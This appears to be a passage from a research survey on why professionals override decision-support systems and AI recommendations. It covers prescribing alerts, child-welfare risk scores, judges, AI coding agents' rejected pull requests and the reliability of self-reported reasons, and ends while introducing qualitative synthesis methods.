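*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical form used in 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. It appeared when a doctor ordered a drug that could interact with something the patient already took. If the combination was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. If it was likely to cause serious injury, she could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a list. She could say that she would monitor the patient, that she would adjust the dose, that the patient had taken both drugs before without trouble, or that no other drug was suitable. She could also choose "Other", in which case she was supposed to type an explanation. Milder warnings appeared without interrupting her.

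The forms for recording override reasons vary widely. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) compared ten American healthcare organisations, whose lists ranged from three reasons to 100. Two organisations required a reason for every override. At the other eight, where giving a reason was optional, doctors gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides. Some employers also involve a second person, such as a pharmacist who checks the order, or require a written explanation, as Allegheny County does when staff override its highest scores.

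Wright and colleagues list four common purposes for collecting reasons. An entry can prove that the doctor knew about the risk if a patient later sues, save the pharmacist a phone call, make the doctor think again, or show which alerts need fixing. These purposes can conflict. A doctor who expects a lawyer to read the entry has a motive to click "will monitor", even if "this alert is useless" would be more helpful to the people who maintain the software.

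### Four million overrides in Riyadh

The largest body of override records comes from prescribing alerts. Most of these alerts are rule-based, meaning the software checks an order against a fixed rule, such as a list of drugs that interact, and does not learn from data. Doctors who override them are often objecting to a simple rule that triggers too many alerts, so their reasons may not apply to a machine-learning model that estimates one patient's risk.

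Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts in the 23 studies reviewed by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Two later reviews pooled the results for drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports an average override rate of 90%, and *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, reports 80%. The individual studies differ so much that neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overriding in both Poly and colleagues' review and the preprint, but O'Sullivan and colleagues thought it revealed little about why doctors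 tire of alerts.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined all 4,446,730 medication alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. On the wards, the software produced about three alerts for each drug ordered. Four-fifths of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and some of these were predictable false alarms. For example, a doctor prescribing 9 milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which the software could treat as duplicates.

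To override an alert, doctors had to choose an entry from a menu.

| Menu entry | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 43.4% |
| No overridden reason selected | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 5.5% |
| Physician addressed | 3.0% |
| All others, including free text | 2.7% |

The top two entries account for 81% of overrides, and neither gives a reason. "Physician approved override" only repeats that the physician overrode the alert. Apart from "Other", the remaining entries record who had considered the alert. None states a fact about the patient or the drug, so a doctor who wanted to explain an override had to type the reason. Doctors typed something in fewer than one in 200 overrides.

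About 68% of those typed entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the rest were real explanations. For example, one doctor issued all of a patient's prescriptions at once because the patient had been struggling with them running out on different days. Others, such as "as order by consultant dr.", recorded whose decision it was but not the reason for it.

If the doctors had spent ten seconds typing a reason for each override, it would have taken them nearly 12,000 hours in total.

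### Judging the override without the reason

Two reviewers in Riyadh checked 307 overridden alerts against the patients' records and considered 79.5% of the overrides appropriate. They judged each override by the patient's clinical circumstances, so it could count as appropriate even if the doctor had typed only "S" as the reason. In a pilot, the reviewers' agreement on these judgements had a kappa of 0.71.

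The reviewers checked similar numbers of most types of alert, although duplicate warnings were far more common than the others. Weighting each type by its share of all overrides raises the share judged appropriate to roughly 87%, but this depends heavily on 37 duplicate warnings. The reviewers were most worried about overrides of alerts for newly recorded allergies, and judged only 16 of 37 appropriate. Doctors overrode these alerts about half the time, much less often than the other types.

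Slight and colleagues used a stricter test, classifying certain drug combinations as inappropriate because of dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. They considered 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, the share of drug interaction overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within the same study applied their team's criteria consistently, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, but the criteria and the alerts differed between teams.

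If reviewers judge a high proportion of overrides appropriate, that is good evidence that the alert fires too often. It is much weaker evidence of why doctors overrode the alert, because the reviewers were looking for a justification, whether or not the doctor had thought of it.

### Promises to monitor

In the Boston practices, doctors gave "will monitor as recommended" as the reason for 44% of the overrides that Slight and colleagues examined. This reason is unusually easy to check because it describes what the doctor will do. The researchers looked for the relevant test in the patients' records, allowing, for example, three weeks for a clotting test. Doctors did the monitoring after only 43 (35.5%) of the 121 appropriate overrides with this reason. When doctors said they would adjust the dose, they did so, or carried out suitable monitoring, in 21 of 35 cases.

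Some of the other doctors may have meant to order a test and forgotten, while others probably clicked the first plausible option. The figures may also be worse than average because the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

A doctor who prescribes both drugs and monitors the patient has followed some of the alert's advice, which is partial acceptance in the terms used earlier. If she forgets the monitoring test, she has overridden the alert completely, but the entry on the form is the same in both cases.

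Wright and colleagues found almost 12,000 overrides in which doctors indicated that they agreed with the alert. One of the reasons they could give was "Order this agent, will stop other drug". Some systems let doctors cancel the new drug but not the old one, so a doctor who wanted to stop the old drug had to override the alert and then remember to stop it.

Blank entries can be misleading too. The Boston doctors chose "Other" 98 times but explained it only 18 times. Slight and colleagues checked the patients' notes in the other 80 cases and found a possible reason in 70, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. These doctors may well have had a reason and seen no point in typing it again. But a reviewer can also find a good reason that the doctor never considered.

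### The same 100 overrides on two forms

An invented example shows how much the list of reasons doctors choose from can shape the results. Suppose doctors at one hospital override a drug interaction alert 100 times, and we know what they were thinking each time. In 40 cases, the doctor knew something about the patient, such as a reassuring blood test from another clinic. In 30, the doctor planned to monitor the patient. In 20, the doctor thought the alert was trivial for any patient, and in 10, the doctor had no particular reason and clicked the first option.

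The hospital's first form has three options, none of which clearly fits a reason based on a fact about the patient. Of the 40 doctors with such a reason, 20 choose "will monitor", since they will see the patient again anyway, 12 choose "not clinically significant" and eight choose "other". The second form adds "patient-specific factors". All 40 now choose that option, and so do five of the doctors who thought the alert was trivial, because the description fits almost any prescription.

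| Option | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor | 60 | 40 |
| Not clinically significant | 32 | 15 |
| Patient-specific factors | Not offered | 45 |
| Other | 8 | 0 |

The doctors made the same decisions for the same reasons with both forms. With the first form, the hospital would conclude that most of them intend to monitor their patients, and might add a button for ordering tests. With the second, it would conclude that the alert lacks context, and might try to connect it to other clinics' results. Neither form gives the true figures of 30 and 40. If "patient-specific factors" came first on the list, the 10 doctors with no reason would choose it and raise its total to 55. The hospital still wouldn't know which facts the alert needs, because nobody had to name one.

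The real lists have similar problems. In the data from Wright and colleagues, "will monitor or take precautions" accounted for about 40% of recorded reasons, although only five of the ten organisations offered it. One organisation, which required a reason every time, supplied two-thirds of the reasons, so the ranking of reasons depends heavily on what its list contained. Seven organisations included reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT Pregnant", usually because they used one list for every kind of alert. Doctors chose irrelevant reasons nearly 85,000 times.

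Free-text comments can reveal reasons that a list of options leaves out. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors who overrode it could say that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose, or they could choose "other". In 98 comments, they added that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, that another doctor was responsible, that the alert disrupted their work, or that they disagreed with it. Apart from "other", the listed options were all ways of following up on the blood pressure, so doctors who thought the advice was wrong had no option for that reason.

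### Who reads the entries

Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* that pharmacists, who are supposed to use prescribers' override reasons when reviewing orders, often find them ambiguous.

Pharmacists may learn more from the patient's record. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. Prescribers were evidently willing to take advice, even though they dismissed most of the software's warnings. The pharmacists could limit their advice to cases that seemed to need it, whereas almost half of the alerts concerned one pair of drug types.

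Free-text comments can help the people who maintain the rules find faults, though their value probably depends on whether anyone acts on them. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, classified every rule at their organisation that had attracted at least ten override comments. The comments exposed malfunctions in 26% of all active rules, and the true share could be higher. The title refers to a simple way of finding such faults by searching the comments for words that irritated users tend to write. A comment such as "this patient is a man", on a pregnancy warning, would identify a faulty rule more quickly than repeated clicks on "not clinically significant".

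### Asking only the people who disagree

The Riyadh doctors also accepted about 215,000 alerts without having to give a reason. Some presumably saw that they had made a mistake. Others may have changed an order because they doubted themselves or didn't want to deal with the menu. The form appears only after a disagreement, so it cannot record confirmation, uncertainty or fear of blame as reasons for accepting an alert.

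Requiring a reason may also discourage overrides, as some organisations intend. Wright and colleagues did not test this, but they reported that doctors overrode 90% and 93% of alerts at the two organisations that required a reason, and between 65% and 95% at the others. Any deterrent effect was too small to distinguish from the other differences between hospitals. Choosing a reason from a menu takes a second or two, much less effort than writing the explanation that Allegheny County requires.

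Stronger barriers are associated with fewer overrides. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders. The barrier may not explain all of this difference, because the hospital used different alert levels for different problems, and doctors may have taken some problems more seriously regardless of the alert level.

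An organisation could get a more balanced record by also asking staff to explain some of their acceptances. Suppose a loan officer accepts 400 recommendations a month and overrides 20. If the bank asked her to explain every override and a random one in 20 acceptances, it would have about 20 explanations of each kind. Overriding would still take her more effort, but the bank could estimate how often she accepts a recommendation because she agrees with it.

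### Categories in Polish job centres

When staff accept a system's decision, their acceptance matters even more if the people affected have little chance to challenge it. Polish job centres began using a profiling tool in 2014. According to GISWatch, frontline staff questioned each unemployed person in a computer-based interview. The system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the total to assign the person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many unemployed people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Someone in the wrong profile therefore depended heavily on the staff member who interviewed them.

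*How Context Matters* (2025) examines how far these staff could oversee the tool. Earlier research had mostly attributed over-reliance to the limits of human thinking, such as a tendency to trust a computer's answer. Using qualitative and quantitative methods, the paper identifies four other kinds of influence: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology.

A counsellor who doubts a profile might still leave it unchanged because she thinks that the regulations give her no discretion, that her manager would object, that judging people's prospects isn't her job, or that the software makes changes awkward. If staff had to explain only the profiles they changed, none of these reasons would be recorded. Staff at a job centre with hardly any overrides would then appear to agree with the algorithm. Training them to trust computers less would not help a counsellor who was worried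 about her manager.

### Judges who ignore the score

Judges have much more freedom to disagree. In the Dane County trial described earlier, bail decisions differed from the displayed recommendation in about a quarter of hearings. That figure doesn't show whether the judge considered the recommendation and rejected it or never looked at it.

Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk assessment for sentencing, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. If such a court required an override form, a judge who had not read the assessment would have to explain why she disagreed with it. She would probably cite the seriousness of the offence or the defendant's record, which could truthfully explain the sentence but have nothing to do with the tool.

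Other judges use scores selectively. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts about pretrial hearings and describes them using scores strategically to manage competing institutional pressures. Esthappan notes that a score may lend legitimacy to an official's decision. A judge who has already decided to release someone could mention a low score in court but leave out a high one. If she cited the score, the court record would make it look as though she had relied on it.

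Staff are unlikely to record some of their reasons for departing from a recommendation. Virginia's sentencing tool recommends some offenders for diversion, meaning a sentence other than jail or prison. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge diverts only about 40% of the people the tool recommends for it. Among eligible offenders, the share diverted fell from 34% to 33% after the state adopted the tool, although following every recommendation could have raised it by up to a quarter. *Roadblock to Reform* suggests that the politicised way judges get and keep their jobs may explain this. A judge who feared losing her job after a diverted offender committed a new crime would be unlikely to write that down. She could cite public safety instead, and a researcher could not tell her entry from a sincere one.

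### Rejected code from AI agents

Programmers now leave large public records of how they respond to AI. Coding agents, which write software with limited supervision, submit their work as pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject). Reviewers often discuss a pull request in writing before deciding, but they don't have to choose a reason from a list, so researchers have to infer the reason from comments and other traces.

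*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) is the most useful of several recent studies because it separates faults in the agent's work from other causes and keeps a category for cases with no visible reason. Of the 353 rejected pull requests it covers, 126 (35.7%) had an observable failure by the agent. Many others were duplicates, had been overtaken by newer changes, had gone inactive or were only tests. The researchers could not identify a cause in 87 of the 266 cases (about a third) from Devin and OpenAI Codex, the two agents with the most pull requests in the sample.

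A simple rejection rate would exaggerate how often reviewers overrode an agent because its code was bad, since it would also count closed tests that were never meant to go into the product, which are not overrides. Rejection rates also vary widely with the sample. Reviewers rejected about 16% of the agents' proposals in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), compared with 9% of those written by people, but 46% of the proposed fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026).

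*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) also reports missing context, with a category for proposals that failed because the agent couldn't access information it needed, such as private data or files in another project. A loan officer can phone an applicant for missing information, whereas the agent had submitted its work without it.

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a lack of confidence in AI-generated code accounted for only 0.2% of the rejected agent proposals. The programmers in the code-review experiment also gave reasons about the code rather than the AI. Reviewers may have judged each proposal on its merits, but their reasons could also hide distrust of AI, since a reviewer who distrusts it can usually find a failing test or an untidy function to mention. Like many such studies, the 2026 paper assigns each rejection a single primary reason, so if a reviewer looked harder for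 faults because an AI wrote the code, her rejection would be counted under the fault she found.

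## Do the reported reasons explain what people do?

A reviewer who rejects an AI agent's code because a test failed may not know whether distrust of AI made her look for a failing test. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how well people can report the causes of their choices. The answer affects how far researchers can trust the reasons people give in interviews, on override forms and in think-aloud sessions.

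### Two views of self-reports

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when it was suggested to them.

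Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often rely on common beliefs about what leads to such choices. They pointed out that outsiders who knew only the outline of an experiment often gave the same explanations as the participants. Such explanations can still be correct, because the plausible cause is often the real one. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know some private facts, such as what they were paying attention to and what they planned to do.

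In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask and when they ask it. Someone working on a problem is aware of some of the information she is using and can say it aloud. This may slow her down but shouldn't change how she solves the problem. Asking her to explain or justify her thinking can change how she solves it, because she has to consider things she otherwise wouldn't. If researchers wait too long, or ask about her habits in general, she may fill the gaps by guessing. Ericsson and Simon thought many of the inaccurate reports in Nisbett and Wilson's paper were answers to such questions. They also warned that think-aloud reports leave out steps that have become automatic.

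A physician choosing a treatment might say aloud that she wants to try fluids first. In an interview, she might say that she always makes her own assessment before looking at the AI's. Both accounts give more reason to trust the first statement, because it reports a plan, while the second sums up hundreds of decisions. Some think-aloud sessions are less reliable than others. In their 2026 study, Sivaraman and colleagues asked the fellows to explain their thinking as if to trainees, which is close to the kind of request that Ericsson and Simon expected to change people's thinking. No researcher questioned the caseworkers in recorded meetings, but they still had to decide what to say in front of colleagues. Doctors fill in override forms at the moment of decision, but they have to justify themselves, often in wording the form provides.

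Even a sincere and well-timed report doesn't show what the person would have done without the stated reason. Each shopper saw the stockings in only one arrangement, so none of them could tell what difference the arrangement made. Researchers can test a reported reason by comparing groups of people or kinds of cases. If loan officers say they override the scoring system because it doesn't account for illness, they should override it more often when an applicant has been ill, and less often once the bank adds illness to the model. Passing such a test is evidence that the reason is a cause of the decision, although the decision may still be a bad one.

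### Ratings of explanations and doses of drugs

People often say that an AI's explanation was useful. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were with what they prescribed. The researchers asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis. The recommendations came from the original AI Clinician, the model that Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt for their 2023 think-aloud study.

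Each doctor made 12 decisions after four practice ones. For some patients, the doctor saw only the medical record. For others, the screen also showed what other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the group the model had placed the patient in. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the doses.

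Doctors who saw the AI's recommended doses prescribed amounts of fluid that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those prescribed by doctors who saw only the record. When doctors also saw an explanation, the difference was 85 millilitres, so the explanation had no measurable extra influence. Doctors later rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained recommendations. Similarly, clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study rated the AI more useful when it gave explanations but did not agree with it more often. Nagendran and colleagues doubt that self-reports are a valid way to assess explanations.

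The doctors may still have been right about what helped them. They were asked whether the explanations were useful, and an explanation can be useful because it exposes a bad recommendation. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. A doctor who discounted a dose for this reason would have followed the AI less closely because of the explanation. Another doctor might have chosen nearly the same dose without the AI, and would have appeared to follow it closely. It would be better to ask doctors about each patient separately and compare each doctor's answer with the change in dose.

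The doctors' enthusiasm for AI, measured by four questions before the experiment, also had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to how closely they followed the AI. The researchers suggest interviews and think-aloud studies to find out what doctors do with the information.

### Overriding a system that looks biased

A belief that the system is biased seems to have a clearer effect. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Participants saw an AI's recommendation for every biography and earned five pence for each correct answer.

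One group saw coloured highlights on job-related words that had influenced the AI, such as "faculty" and "phd". Another saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband", "wife" and "dance". A third group saw no highlights. The highlights came from two models, but the researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed, so everyone received the same recommendations. Eight of the 14 recommendations were correct. The other six followed stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

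People who saw the gendered words rated the AI's procedures as less fair than people who saw the job-related words (2.5 against 3.5 out of 5), and overrode the AI more often. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. The researchers assigned the highlighted words at random, so the words did affect how often people overrode the AI. It is less certain that they did so by making the AI seem unfair. Participants rated fairness after finishing the task, and some may have called the AI unfair because they had overridden it often.

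Suspecting bias did not help people decide which recommendations to override. When they overrode more wrong recommendations, they also overrode more correct ones, and accuracy stayed between 57% and 60% in all three groups, about what the AI would have achieved alone. People who saw the gendered words highlighted were more likely to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one. Without highlights, participants mistook women professors for teachers more often than they did men professors, by 19.3 percentage points. The gendered highlights reduced the gap to 9.7 points, partly because participants mistook more of the men for teachers.

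People also judged how biased the AI was by the highlighted words rather than by its mistakes. Those who saw job-related words thought the AI was fairer, although they received the same stereotyped recommendations as the others. If a bank's loan officers never complain about bias, that may only be because the explanations they see mention income and debt.

### Fairness and the employer's interests

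Professionals may recognise discrimination and still go along with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. It involved no real jobs or loans. The "applicants" were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much money to return to a lender. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and the professional's pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved or how much that person had returned.

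Some professionals decided alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed the two AIs equally often. With the generic AI, their choices shifted against women and Italians.

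After the experiment, the researchers held interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, who saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. This could explain why the warning had so little effect, but the experiment can't confirm it because nobody in it had an employer to represent.

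The closest thing to a company's interests was the participants' own pay, and they did not pursue it very consistently. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. They may not have realised that they were earning less as a result, since nobody told them whether the AI's recommendations had paid off. The interviewees complained about this lack of feedback.

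The interviewees also thought they could judge an applicant's individual situation and softer qualities better than an AI. That may be true at work, but it can't justify the overrides in the experiment, where participants saw only six facts about each applicant and couldn't talk to anyone.

Participants' stated preferences were a better guide to their behaviour. Before choosing, they said which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they favoured. These preferences helped to predict their choices about equally well whether they used either AI or no AI. However, the researchers had shown each participant a table of the preferences that participant had stated, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

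### Clinicians who disagreed with an accurate AI

People who override a system often believe they know better. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) did not ask anyone for reasons, but the results in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* can be used to check how often such a belief would be right. Three professors and ten residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums without help. Three months later, they diagnosed the same photographs while seeing the AI's answers. The main question was whether each ear had one of two diseases or neither, and the AI was right for 95 of the 100.

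The clinician and the AI disagreed in 499 of the 1,300 first diagnoses. Yi and colleagues counted the AI's answer as accepted if the clinician's second diagnosis matched it.

| | First diagnosis differed from the AI's | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct after accepting | Correct after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 65.8% | 48 of 50 | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84.0% | 152 of 157 | 14 of 30 |
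| Junior residents | 236 | 79.7% | 179 of 188 | 8 of 48 |
| All | 499 | 79.2% | 95.9% | 31.7% |

Clinicians who rejected the AI's answer were therefore wrong about two times in three, largely because the AI was so accurate that there were few wrong answers to catch. Their doubts still had some value, because they rejected the AI more often when it was wrong. A calculation from the published counts shows that, in these disagreements, clinicians rejected at least two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers and at most 16% of its right ones. Junior residents' rejections were the least reliable, with only one in six correct.

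The test was also hard for the clinicians. They saw the same still photographs as the AI, without the patient's history or a chance to examine the ear, so they had no context that the AI lacked. The researchers kept only photographs on which two experienced specialists agreed, which probably removed many of the cases where a professor's experience would matter most.

Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. In 33 cases, a clinician first gave the correct diagnosis, then gave a wrong one three months later, even though the AI's correct answer was on the screen. People evidently read the same photograph differently on different days. The clinicians took a median of three seconds over each photograph, with or without the AI. If asked later why they rejected its answer, they would probably have described what they saw in the photograph, but they would have had very little deliberation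 to remember.

### Missing context and a faulty score

A fault in the Allegheny County tool allowed an unusual test of missing context as a reason for overriding a score. For some families, the fault fed wrong values into the model, so workers saw a score that was too high or too low, but they could still look up the correct records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

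If workers override the score because they have facts it leaves out, they should override it more often when it is based on wrong facts. In most respects they did. They investigated 66% of all reports the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference was larger when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This suggests the workers had good reason for concern.

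Workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. They could have produced much the same pattern by reading the records, listening to the caller and giving the score limited attention. But they did not ignore the tool altogether, since they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, up from 58% of comparable reports before the tool existed.

The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they investigated families with an overestimated score about as often as other families with the same displayed score. Context may not be the only reason. Like the Douglas County teams, these workers may have feared missing a child in danger more than investigating needlessly.

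The missing facts in this case were already in the county's database. The results show that workers used information beyond the score, but not whether it came from the records or from the phone call, the source workers often stressed in interviews.

### Influence that nobody would report

Caseworkers in the Douglas County transcripts rarely changed a decision after seeing a score, but a randomised trial in another county suggests that a tool can still affect what happens to children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) gave teams of child-protection workers access to a risk score for a random selection of reported families (total sample 4,681). Children in the group with access had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group.

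The teams with access seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate. They did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that teams wrote during their discussions and found that access to the score led teams to pay more attention to family structure and to changes in a family's circumstances. The gains were concentrated in complicated reports. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation.

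If so, a team that would have decided differently without the tool could still explain its decision entirely by facts about the family, much as the programmers in the code-review experiment explained theirs by the code. The team's members could not know that the tool had changed their decision, because they never saw how the meeting would have gone without a score.

The transcripts alone therefore can't show that the Douglas County tool had no effect. The trial there appears to be the one Grimon and Mills attribute to Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), who found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. Grimon and Mills say that trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on later outcomes because of COVID disruption and a different method of randomisation.

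### Two comparisons of racial disparities

Allegheny County workers have also used missing context to explain a pattern across thousands of decisions. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* compares workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. It was written by a co-author of the research it summarises. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares workers who had the tool with workers before the county introduced it.

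| | Comparison | Difference between Black and white children |
|---|---|---|
| GroupLens | Workers with the tool and the tool alone | 7 points with workers, 18 points with the tool alone |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Workers with the tool and workers before it | 3.3 points smaller with the tool |

Both figures concern the share of children whose reports led to an investigation. They are compatible because workers using a tool can produce a smaller disparity than either the tool or the workers would alone. GroupLens' comparison can't show that introducing the tool made disparities worse, since the county never let the tool decide alone.

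The GroupLens researchers showed workers the difference between 7 and 18 points and asked them to explain it. Workers thought the tool gave too high a score to families with long records of contact with public services, the police or the child-welfare agency, and that this affected Black families more. A few said they consciously tried to reduce disparities, but most described the reduction as a side effect of looking at the whole situation, for example by disregarding a prison sentence from ten years ago.

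This account is plausible, but the figures don't confirm it. According to a 2019 study that GroupLens cites, the gap was 9 points before the tool existed. Workers who never looked at the score would presumably have kept a gap of about that size, so they would have appeared to halve the tool's disparity without correcting anything. Workers also couldn't have observed the overall pattern in their own work. They were explaining a chart, and someone who had never worked at the agency might have given the same explanation, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted.

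Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap in removals from home within three months also shrank by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Two of those colleagues, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped to develop the tool. The reductions occurred mainly among high-risk reports, where the county's rule on investigations applies, so the rule may have contributed as much as the score did.

### When giving a reason changes the choice

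Asking people for reasons can also change the decisions that researchers want to explain. In the experiment in *Think Before You Accept*, 129 students on a university data science course each wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from a language model. Four suggestions were sound and four were deliberately flawed. A flawed suggestion might, for example, cite an invented theory with fictitious references or recommend irrelevant data. About half of the students, chosen at random, had to write a brief justification each time they accepted or rejected a suggestion.

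| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No justification required | 65% | 81% |
| Justification required | 41% | 86% |

The small difference for sound suggestions could be due to chance, so the requirement seems to have made students more selective without making them more negative. Students who had to write justifications also took longer. The median time was about five minutes among those who did not accept all eight suggestions, compared with two minutes for students who had nothing to write.

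Students often gave thin justifications, like the general endorsements described earlier. Some repeated benefits promised in the AI's text, such as better flow. Others correctly rejected a flawed suggestion but said only that they didn't need it, with no sign that they had noticed the flaw. A researcher who read only these answers might conclude that the requirement had failed. The experiment does not show why the requirement worked, but having to stop at each suggestion may have mattered more than what students wrote.

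Ericsson and Simon expected requests for justification to affect thinking, and here the effect was large. Researchers who ask for a reason after every decision may therefore see more careful decisions than people make when nobody asks. Asking has this effect only when people put effort into their answers. The Riyadh doctors who typed "S" into the override form gave theirs almost no thought.

The students also had to justify their choice whether they accepted or rejected, so neither option saved them any writing. An override form that requires reasons only from people who disagree might not make anyone more selective.

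## Which reasons recur across studies

A hotline worker may override a computer's output because they know that a child's father is in jail. A doctor who knows that a patient can't tolerate a drug has much the same reason for overriding one. To find out how widely people share such a reason, a researcher has to combine studies that asked different people different questions. Health researchers have several methods for doing this, and call the results qualitative evidence syntheses.

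### Combining the findings of separate studies

Thomas and Harden (2008), in *Methods for the thematic synthesis of qualitative research in systematic reviews*, describe a three-stage method. Reviewers first code the findings of published studies line by line, then group the codes into descriptive themes that stay close to what the studies reported. Finally, they build analytical themes, which answer the review's own question and may not appear in any of the studies.

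A review of eight studies of children's views on healthy eating produced 36 codes and 12 descriptive themes. Few of the findings directly addressed what would get children to eat more fruit and vegetables, so the reviewers had to infer an answer. One of their six analytical themes was that children do not see it as their role to be interested in health, which suggested promoting fruit as tasty rather than healthy. The reviewers then looked at trials of healthy-eating programmes and found that programmes that fitted the children's views tended to work better. Similarly, if a review of override reasons concluded that staff override systems because they know facts the systems lack, it could check whether staff override less often in trials that let them enter those facts.

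The sociologists George Noblit and Dwight Hare developed meta-ethnography in 1988. *Improving reporting of meta-ethnography* (France, Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) describes its seven phases, from choosing the method to writing up. The central step is translation, where reviewers look for the same concept in different studies, even if the wording differs. For example, participants in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops wanted to be able to ask for an exception, and some respondents to the German survey wanted a conversation in which people could explain their circumstances. A reviewer might translate both into "a chance to be heard".

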